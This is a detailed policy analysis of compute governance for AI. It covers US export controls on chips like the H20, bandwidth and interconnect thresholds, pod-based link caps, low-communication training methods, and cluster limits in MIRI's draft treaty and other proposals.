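The legal basis was nevertheless a rule about processing power. US regulations restrict exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, which they define as systems that perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within a certain volume. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this speed. To stay below it, the three buyers would have had to divide their order among almost 500 separate clusters. This is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that the rule applied, since companies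 have strong reasons to build larger clusters.

The requirement immediately stopped H20 sales to China. NVIDIA had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April, and NVIDIA (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In the following quarter, NVIDIA (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China.

Fortune (2025) reports that the government then reversed its position, signalling in late July that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China. When BIS approved the licences in August, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales, according to Compute Law Blog. John Moolenaar objected on behalf of the House Select Committee on the CCP, arguing in a letter that the H20 was well ahead of Chinese chips, particularly in high-bandwidth memory (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *U.S.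 legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*).

The H20 had the same memory in August as in April, so the reversal is poor evidence that officials had found the bandwidth limit too strict. NVIDIA still needed a licence for each sale, so the limit remained in force. Chinese regulators soon banned purchases of the H20 anyway, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

### Adding memory to the chip rules

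The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to cover chips like the H20 with a general rule instead of letters to individual companies. BIS could control every data-center chip that contains HBM of a kind it already controls as a separate item. This would be simple because BIS could reuse the existing definition, but a chip with one stack would face the same rule as a chip with eight. Alternatively, BIS could add memory bandwidth to the chip measures it already uses, TPP and performance density. The Institute considers this more flexible because BIS could choose the threshold and update it later. In January 2026, BIS added a bandwidth figure for whole chips, 6,500 GB/s, to its licence review policy.

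One objection to both options is that fast memory has uses other than AI. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and updates each one many times. It performs few operations on each number it reads, so its speed often depends on memory bandwidth, as the speed of text generation does. A bandwidth limit would therefore affect laboratories that do not work on language models.

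Regulators could try to spare scientific chips by applying the memory limit only to chips that also have a high TPP, but this would hardly help. Generating 1,080 tokens per second with the 70 GB model takes about 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 1,200. A scientific chip that performs 20 trillion 64-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1,280, so any TPP threshold low enough to cover a chip running the model at that speed would also cover the scientific chip.

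The burden depends on what the rule requires. If a laboratory only has to register its chips, it can continue its simulations after some paperwork. An export control is harsher because BIS may refuse the licence, and a Chinese weather service could then lose access to the best hardware for its work.

Desktop computers are easier to exempt from a bandwidth limit. The RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s and the H20 has 4,000 GB/s, so a limit of 2,500 GB/s would cover the H20 but not the RTX 5090. The 1,400 GB/s limit in Intel's reported notice would cover both, unless the rule exempted gaming cards. The Institute's first option avoids this problem by covering only chips that companies design or market for data centers.

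A limit on capacity is harder to confine to data centers, because some desktops let the graphics processor use a large shared memory. A hypothetical desktop with 128 GB of shared memory and a bandwidth of 270 GB/s could hold more data than an H20, but it would run the 70 GB model at fewer than four tokens per second. Regulators could exempt such a desktop by restricting only chips that exceed limits on both capacity and bandwidth.

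That exemption is safer for dense models than for mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model with 120 GB of weights that used only 6 GB of them per token would fit on the same desktop and could generate up to 45 tokens per second, not far below the H20's speed with the 70 GB model.

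## Thresholds on the links between chips

Limits on processing power and memory apply to individual chips, but developers train leading models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A regulator could therefore restrict the links between chips instead of the speed of each chip. The United States tried a mild limit of this kind in October 2022 and dropped it a year later. Researchers have since proposed a far stricter one, which would divide a data center into small groups of chips with almost no connection between the groups.

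### What chips exchange during training

Developers usually spread a training run over many chips with data parallelism. They give each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the training text. In every round, each group calculates how its copy's weights should change. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

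There is one gradient for each weight, so the updates are about as large as the model itself. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, they come to 140 GB per round. Engineers give network speeds in gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and a byte has eight bits, so:

seconds to send the updates = 140 × 8 ÷ link speed in Gbit/s

The transfer takes about 45 seconds at 25 Gbit/s and about 0.35 seconds at 3,200 Gbit/s. Suppose the calculations in each round take six seconds, and the chips wait for the updates before they continue. A round then takes 51 seconds with the slow link and 6.35 seconds with the fast one, so the same chips take about eight times as long to train the same model with the slow link.

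This example is simplified. Each group has to receive the average as well as send its own gradients, and real systems can transfer some of the data while the chips calculate. But the amounts are realistic. Scher and Thiergart do the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. A round took 6.2 seconds, and each group had to send about 810 GB and receive the same amount, which is about 131 GB per second in each direction.

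The chips inside a group need even faster links, because each holds only part of the model and they must exchange intermediate results many times in every round. On NVIDIA's chips, NVLink carries much of this traffic.

### The 600 GB/s limit of October 2022

BIS's first rule on AI chips covered a chip only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800, on the measure that BIS later replaced with TPP, and a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s across its inputs and outputs in both directions. A company could take a chip out of the rule by getting below either limit.

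NVIDIA chose to slow down the links on the chips it made for Chinese customers. Its A100, the data-center chip before the H100, could exchange 600 GB/s over NVLink. The A800, the version for China, had the same processing power for AI but only 400 GB/s. For the later H800, NVIDIA cut the H100's NVLink from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Other ports also counted towards the limit, which may be why NVIDIA went so far below 600 GB/s. With 128 GB/s of PCIe, the H800's total is 528 GB/s.

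The H800's slower links might matter little. If, for example, H100s spent 10% of each training round waiting for NVLink, H800s would wait 2.25 times as long, and the whole round would take 12.5% longer. A company could make up for that by buying about an eighth more chips.

BIS removed the link test in October 2023. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gives three reasons: public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. BIS did not separately explain in the rule what was wrong with the link test, but it had found that chips outside the old limits trained models nearly as well as restricted ones. The A800 and H800 are the obvious examples. Both scored above 4,800, so they came under the controls once the link test was removed.

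The test was also hard to apply. One commenter asked BIS to define the transfer rate and to explain how to add it up over all inputs and outputs. (BIS replied that it was keeping the parameter, but the revised entry doesn't contain it.)

Much of the trouble came from joining the two limits with "and", which let designers avoid the rule by reducing whichever property was easiest to give up. BIS joined the main limits of the 2023 rule with "or". It did the same in its April 2025 letter about the H20, so matching that chip's interconnect bandwidth was enough to trigger the licence requirement.

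### Fast links inside a pod, slow links outside

The A800 and H800 remained good training chips because 400 GB/s is still very fast. Scher and Thiergart propose a much lower limit, just above what inference needs. Operators would group their chips into pods of about 128. Chips in the same pod would have normal links, at 400 Gbit/s or more, but the pod would have only a very slow connection to everything outside it.

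Inference would still work because only customers' prompts and the answers to them have to enter or leave the pod, and both are short strings of tokens. But a pod that takes part in a larger training run has to exchange an update for every weight in the model.

Scher and Thiergart estimate both amounts for Llama 3.1 405B. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary. Scaling up Meta's figures for 16 chips, they calculate that a pod could read about 40,000 tokens of prompts per second, which takes 85 KB/s. Ordinary training takes about 1.5 million times as much. They then allow for training methods that need less communication, by assuming that pods exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them to a hundredth of their size. Their suggested limit lies between this reduced training traffic and the traffic for inference:

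| Traffic for a pod of 128 H100s | Speed in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 MB/s |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s) |
| Inference, reading prompts | 85 KB/s |
| Inference, writing answers | 17 KB/s |

BIS's old limit allowed a single chip to exchange almost 600 GB/s, counting both directions. That is about 2.4 million times what this proposal allows for a whole pod.

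At 125 KB/s, even the compressed updates, about 8.1 GB, take 18 hours to leave the pod. The chips calculate for only about ten minutes between exchanges, so training takes roughly 100 times longer than with normal links. The 70-billion-parameter model has updates about a sixth as large, so under the same assumptions its training would take about 18 times longer than with normal links. A cap that rules out training the largest models may therefore still allow training of smaller ones.

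Developers can also split a model by layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. Each pod then holds some of the layers and sends its results for each token to the next pod, which usually requires sending less data than exchanging gradients. But if the results for each token are 5,000 16-bit numbers, the capped link can carry only 12.5 tokens per second, while Llama's training run processed about 2.6 million per second. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even if compression and other improvements made the capped run 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

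The cap would cause problems for legitimate users too. Loading Llama into a pod at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that briefly restores full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Inspectors would then have to watch how operators used the full-speed periods. Images and video need far more data than text and might not fit through the capped link. One solution is to restrict most pods to text and supervise the rest more closely.

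Smaller pods could also restrict inference with very large models. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on eight H100s, so an operator with pods of four could claim that it was not running models of that size. But that claim depends on the number format, because at 4 bits the weights take up about 200 GB and would fit in the 320 GB of memory on four H100s.

### Enforcing and checking the limit

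Pods do not require new chips. An operator would install network equipment with a switch for the two speeds, and inspectors would check it through random visits and security cameras. They would also have to monitor the supply of cables and network devices, in case someone disguised fast equipment as slow. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years. Since the inspectors would only look at the wiring, they wouldn't need access to the operator's code, data or model weights, which rival governments would be very reluctant to show one another.

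The slow connection must also be the only connection. A hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone, at about 500 Mbit/s, would carry 500 times as much data as the cap allows. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

Network equipment is easy to replace. This helps if governments later decide that large training runs are safe, but it also means that a government leaving the agreement could quickly restore its clusters.

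Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set" in 2024, in which the manufacturer builds a list of partners into each chip, and the chip can exchange data at high speed only with those. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how a "root of trust", a protected component that checks whether the hardware and its software are genuine, could detect unauthorised changes and disable the chip. In a more flexible design, each chip has a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners, which a regulator can change later.

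Encryption could enforce these restrictions if the chips encrypted everything they sent and the regulator controlled which other chips received the keys. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt data on its PCIe connection, but NVLink would probably need similar ones. Existing network-management software would be simpler to use, but the operator could tamper with it. Switches and network cards are also hard to rely on, because each has information only about the devices directly connected to it, not about the size of the whole cluster.

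Fixed sets of chips complicate repairs. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so technicians need a way to add replacements to the list without making it possible to add extra chips. Security is also a problem, because a few compromised devices could carry updates between supposedly separate pods. An attacker would therefore not have to break the protection on every chip.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes fixed sets and bandwidth limits as conditions for exporting chips, and warns that some mechanisms of this kind may need years of research before they are secure. Pods with ordinary network equipment could start sooner, but they need a country that admits inspectors.

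### Training methods that need less communication

The main objection to any cap on links is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips. One reason they do this, unrelated to regulation, is the demand for electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the largest training runs already need well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households, and could need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power is hard to get in one place, so several AI companies already train models across more than one data center.

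The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many rounds before the groups average their changes. In the 70-billion-parameter example, exchanging updates over the 25 Gbit/s link after every six-second round adds 45 seconds each time. Exchanging them once every 100 rounds adds 45 seconds to ten minutes of calculation, a delay of about 7%.

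The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. Scher and Thiergart review the early results. With 150 million parameters, DiLoCo performed about as well as ordinary training even when the groups exchanged updates only every 500 rounds. With 1.1 billion parameters, a later open version was slightly worse with exchanges every 125 rounds, and worse still with exchanges every 500. Another team reported good results with 7 billion parameters, but apparently did not adjust for the total amount of computing, so its comparison is weaker evidence of how much quality is lost.

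Compression reduces the size of each exchange. A method called CocktailSGD made updates 117 times smaller without harming the model, although the researchers tested it on fine-tuning, not initial training. Scher and Thiergart multiply the savings from less frequent exchanges and from compression to get their 10,000-fold reduction. They admit that this calculation is imprecise, and the result is an estimate of what may be possible for a large model.

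Developers have since run larger experiments, using DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) extends the research to low-budget hardware by combining the method with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open training program, which he advertises as "the best ChatGPT that $100 can buy". Two papers from 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* and *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, apply low-communication methods to initial training, the stage that a cap on links is mainly meant to restrict.

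*LACCO* (2026) is part of a line of research on overlapping, in which chips keep calculating while their updates travel. Overlapping can hide the delay completely if the transfer takes less time than the calculation. Under the proposed cap, the transfer would take 18 hours and the calculation ten minutes, so overlapping them would save only about 1% of the time. To make training practical at that speed, researchers would have to reduce the data that chips send much further.

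### How large decentralised runs have become

In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training run used about 0.1% as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. This often-cited estimate is based on the largest models that Pluralis Research, Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained over the internet.

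Epoch AI's figures support the estimate. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports Epoch's finding that the largest decentralised runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so these runs used about 0.012% to 0.12% as much compute.

These figures date from January 2026 or earlier, so the ratio may have changed. Epoch found that the computing used in decentralised runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the ratio would quadruple every year and the gap would close in about five years. That is a long time to sustain 20-fold growth that began with very small runs, and Epoch warns that catching up would take "an astounding amount of resources".

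The estimate also covers only training over the internet. A large company or a government could lay dedicated fibre-optic cables between its data centers and exchange data much faster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, although it says companies will probably build multi-gigawatt data centers first. The 0.1% figure is therefore poor evidence of what a determined government could do with many medium-sized sites.

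However, dedicated networks are easier to monitor. Epoch AI argues that computing is easy to track when it sits in large data centers, even if there are many of them connected by fibre. Regulators would still have to count the sites together. They might not do so under the US supercomputer rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that it did not intend the rule to cover computers connected over the internet across long distances. An international agreement that defines a cluster would also have to settle whether to count distant sites together.

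### What a cap on links can and cannot prevent

A cap on links would be most useful in data centers that governments already know about. With normal links, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. If the cap made training 100 times slower, the same run would take about 40 years. Even if new methods reduced the necessary traffic by another factor of ten, the run would take about four years, and most developers would have little use for the model by then.

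The cap would fail if training needed no more communication than inference. In the calculation for Llama, that would take a 150-fold reduction in training traffic beyond the 10,000-fold reduction already assumed. Scher and Thiergart think it unlikely that researchers will reduce traffic that far, but they expect that regulators may have to adjust the cap. Regulators have some room to lower it, because operators could probably compress text to less than one bit per token, instead of the 17 bits used in the estimate.

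A cap on links between pods does not limit what a single pod can do on its own. Running at 40% of their peak for a year, 128 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as the largest decentralised training run that Epoch counted. Newer chips can do more. Measured by TPP, 128 of NVIDIA's B200s equal about 290 H200s. A rule that defines a pod by its number of chips would therefore become looser with every generation of chips, unless regulators also limited the pod's total processing power.

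Pods could also do much of the work of training without exchanging any gradients. For example, generating attempts for reinforcement learning is inference. The capped connection can carry about 59,000 tokens per second, more than the estimated 40,000 that a pod can read, so the cap would not slow this work. Scher and Thiergart warn that if generating training data became most of the work of training, their cap might do little to slow development. Developers would then need fast links only for the smaller part of the work, updating the weights.

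A limit on total computation would cover both cases, because it counts operations wherever the chips perform them. It would also be simpler to define. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer FLOP as the main trigger for intervention. They consider interconnect bandwidth too complex and variable for that purpose but useful for secondary checks.

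Enforcing a limit on total computing requires verifying what the chips did, and a cap on links could reduce that work. An agreement might put most inference chips in pods, where inspectors would mainly check the wiring and the total number of chips. They could then require detailed records of computing only from data centers that kept normal links. Some of those would belong to AI developers with permission to train, and others to scientific laboratories, whose large simulations also depend on fast communication between chips.

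## Thresholds on groups of chips

The most powerful single-die data-center chip not covered by the US chip thresholds has about 15% of the H200's processing power. A company could match the processing power of 1,000 H200s by buying about 6,700 of these uncontrolled chips. A rule meant to restrict large AI projects therefore has to define which chips count as a group and then add up their processing power.

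### Which chips belong together

Suppose a rule covers any owner with more than 16 chips, and four laboratories in one university building have five H100s each. The rule applies if the university counts as the owner of all 20 chips, but not if each laboratory counts as a separate owner. Companies can also divide chips among subsidiaries, so regulators would have to work out who controls each subsidiary.

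Counting by location gives 20, which an inspector can check by walking through the building. But this method would group together servers with unrelated owners if they shared a data center, and would separate one company's servers if they were in two cities.

Counting by network links treats the laboratories' servers as one group if they share a fast network, because they can then work as a single machine. Counting by shared workload comes closest to what regulators care about, which is whether the chips are training the same model. It is also the hardest to check, because the laboratories could begin a joint training run one day and return to separate work the next without moving a chip or a cable.

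### The covered chip cluster in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, groups chips by location, links and workload, regardless of who owns them. It defines a covered chip cluster as a group of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. These limits are 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is a combined TPP of 253,184, and 1,280 GB of memory.

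Chips count as one networked cluster if any of these conditions is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Someone has networked them to work on the same task.

The university's 20 H100s are in the same place, so the draft would cover them even if no cable joined the laboratories. One of the draft's examples is three servers with eight H100s each in one building. Two such servers would have exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition. A single GB200 NVL72, an NVIDIA server with 72 chips, is a covered cluster by itself.

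The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centers are slower, so home computers don't become a cluster just by being online. Two offices with ten H100s each would remain separate groups if a 1 Gbit/s line connected them, but a 40 Gbit/s fibre would make them one cluster of 20. Several slower cables with the same total speed would also make them one cluster, because the test adds up all the connections.

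But the speed test cannot prevent joint training. Its limit is 25,000 times higher than the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest for a pod, and the two offices could still train one model over the slower line if they rarely exchanged updates. The draft's condition about working on the same task covers this case, but inspectors could apply it only if they knew what the chips were doing, and the draft leaves groups this small unmonitored.

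### What the owner of a covered cluster must do

Governments would have 120 days to bring every covered cluster into facilities declared to the agreement's technical body. They would also give that body a register of the chips, with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and links, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction.

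Private owners could keep their large data centers where they are, as long as they admitted inspectors. The university might have to move its chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

Smaller groups of chips could remain unmonitored if their owners did not combine them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembled a cluster from loose chips. The MIRI draft does not require a register of every such chip, on the grounds that few would probably be unaccounted for once governments had catalogued the clusters.

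### Why the limit includes memory

The draft's commentary describes operations per second as the most relevant measure of a chip and memory as less important. The definition includes memory to prevent illegal distributed training, in which several small groups train one model together.

In most low-communication methods, each group holds its own copy of the whole model, so a group's memory limits the size of the model. Training also takes much more memory than inference, because the chips must store gradients and running averages of earlier updates along with the weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 GB is enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters. For inference at 8 bits per weight, the same memory could hold a model with a trillion parameters and still have room for users' conversations. The memory limit therefore restricts training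 by small operators much more than their use of existing models.

For some chips, the memory limit is stricter than the limit on computing capacity. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so 16 H200s would satisfy the computing limit, but the memory limit allows only nine. A 2026 study found that cluster limits based on computing power alone are incomplete.

### Is 16 chips too few?

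The number 16 comes largely from the draft's limits on training. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Its authors assume that an unmonitored group of 16 H100s trains with 8-bit numbers and reaches half of its peak speed:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

The same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. The authors accept this because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. They also point out that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

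One critic of the proposal thought a limit of 16 chips was a bit too low. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 16 H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed would need almost 2,000 years for one that size. Since runs that large have not yet caused a catastrophe, the critic suggested allowing 64 chips. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years to train a model that matches today's leading ones.

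The reply to this objection was that the proposed ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times lower than the figure in the objection, and that developers can now train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed. Dividing 2,000 years by 500 and then by two gives two years. With 64 chips, a banned run would take six months.

Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is about the ban on training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that the ban starts well below the computing used to train today's leading models, which MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. But nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right decision is to brake. It also expects better algorithms to make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more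 productive by the time an agreement takes effect. An agreement that set the ban at 10²⁵ FLOP could allow 160 chips and keep the same two-year margin.

A limit of 160 would affect fewer universities and small companies but would hardly be easier to enforce. MIRI admits that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can find most data centers with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels. A facility with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment on the outside. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that deliberately hides its chips could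 make detection harder.

Inspectors would have to find small clusters mainly through sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, which is enough for more than 60,000 groups of 16.

A low limit can be useful even when inspectors cannot find every cluster. If they discover 100 undeclared H100s, they have found a violation and don't need to prove what the chips were doing. Under a limit of 1,000, the owner could claim the chips were only answering customers' questions.

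A limit of 16 chips may be too high for another of the draft's rules, which bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP because many of these models are already public and nobody can recall them. Sixteen H100s would reach that figure in 73 days. Making such a run take two years would require lowering the cluster limit to fewer than two H100s. The draft mentions a possible reduction to eight, which would double the time to 146 days. For this kind of training, the draft therefore relies much more on people obeying the ban than on limiting the size of their clusters.

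### Limits in other proposals

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set numerical thresholds. Two are MIRI's draft and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The others, both from 2025, are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. These last two define cluster limits in FLOP/s, which convert as follows:

H100-equivalents = FLOP/s ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴)

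The comparison doesn't specify a number format for these limits. The conversion assumes 16-bit numbers, and the results would be half as large for 8-bit ones.

| | Training needs approval or a licence above | Training banned above | Clusters need monitoring or a licence above | Clusters banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | no limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
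| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000) |

MIRI's draft has the lowest cluster limit, but a cluster at that limit could complete a banned run soonest. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the draft's ban on training. The largest cluster that *Keep the Future Human* allows without a licence, running at half its stated speed, would need 63 years to reach that proposal's ban. The equivalent figure for *A Narrow Path* is over 600 years. Both of these proposals can exempt much larger clusters because their bans begin at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's threshold.

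*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also ban very large clusters, whereas MIRI's draft allows clusters of any size as long as inspectors monitor them. A ban on size is a safeguard in case a licensed operator deceives the inspectors. It works better in *A Narrow Path*, where the largest legal cluster would take about six years to complete a banned run, than in *Keep the Future Human*, where it would take less than eight months. But the stricter limit in *A Narrow Path* would require a company with 100,000 H100s in one data center to remove nine-tenths of them.

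### The US rule on renting chips

US export controls now use a total for groups of chips too, but for a narrower purpose. Chinese companies had been renting powerful chips in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts this. A supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center provides or will provide a large amount of computing power to a company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. A company is "from" one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

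The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", according to the National Law Review (2026). Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

For the newer B200, the threshold is about 333 chips. INF Tech leased 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If each had the same TPP as a B200, their aggregate TPP would be about 83 million, almost seven times the threshold.

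BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites connected physically or digitally into a single pooled resource. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H200s in Osaka and 500 in Seoul. If the two sites share the work, their aggregate TPP is about 15.8 million and the supplier needs a licence. If they operate independently, each provides about 7.9 million, and this part of the rule apparently doesn't apply.

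The definition has no minimum connection speed like MIRI's 25 Gbit/s, so operators can't avoid it by choosing a slightly slower cable. But they are also less certain which sites count. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes sites that replicate data "as a unified whole" among its examples. Cloud companies often copy data between sites as a backup, and they will want to know whether that is enough for the sites to count.

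### Who has to check the customers

The supplier must ask the data center how it checks its customers and whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and it must keep records of the answers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

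The rule covers computing power that a Chinese company obtains through an intermediary. It also covers a customer from another country that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data center operators may therefore need information about their customers' customers, which their existing contracts may not entitle them to.

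These duties continue after delivery. If a data center bought 2,000 H200s for Japanese customers and rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company two years later, it would then need a licence, even though the original sale was legal. A supplier that delivers chips without a licence must warn the buyer about this. Data centers that provided more than the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the parties file a report.

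The rule limits what companies from listed countries can rent, not the size of clusters in general. A Japanese company could fill a data center in Japan with 100,000 H200s for Japanese customers without coming closer to the 12 million threshold. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship any number of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports that include the chips' TPP and quantity.

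BIS's threshold would be far too high for MIRI's purposes. It is about 47 times MIRI's limit for an unmonitored group, and 758 H200s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The threshold makes more sense as a way to keep Chinese companies from training leading models on rented chips, since the same 758 chips would take about 21 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

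## Reasons to tighten a threshold over time

A limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored groups of chips lets their owners train better models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations. A regulator who wants to keep what those owners can do constant has to keep lowering the limit.

Another reason to tighten a threshold is that uncontrolled chips accumulate. MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the world's total. Someone who wants to collect 1,000 chips needs 2% of the supply if 50,000 are in circulation, but only 1% if 100,000 are, and the smaller share is easier to buy unnoticed.

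Training methods also increasingly work over slower links. Ten groups of 16 H100s in separate towns would each be within MIRI's limit. If they could train one model together over ordinary internet connections without losing efficiency, they would complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days, compared with two years for one group. Even at half the efficiency, they would finish in five months.

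Regulators may also learn that smaller models are more dangerous than they thought. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that improvements after initial training, such as fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. A model trained with 10²² FLOP might then perform like one trained with up to 3 × 10²³. Specialised models can also be a concern at a small scale. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general models, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

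### The 16-chip limit in effective compute

Of these changes, better algorithms are the easiest to put into numbers. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* uses this definition:

effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, the efficiency gain is threefold. Gains from better training data count in the same way as gains from better algorithms.

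Sixteen H100s that run for a year at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a one-year run on the 16 chips that begins a year from now will be equivalent to 6 × 10²³ of today's operations, and one that begins in two years will be equivalent to 1.8 × 10²⁴. A run that begins in about a year and a half could produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces today. It would still be legal under MIRI's draft, because it would use only a fifth of the operations at which the ban begins.

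To keep the effective compute constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by the same factor every year:

cap after t years = 16 ÷ (yearly improvement)ᵗ

With threefold improvement each year, the cap drops to 5.3 H100s after one year and 1.8 after two, and falls below a single H100 after about two and a half years. With sixfold improvement, that takes about a year and a half. Assuming that the chips run at 40% of their peak doesn't affect these dates, because it changes the starting and later amounts by the same proportion.

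### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in initial training fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, quotes three similar estimates, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

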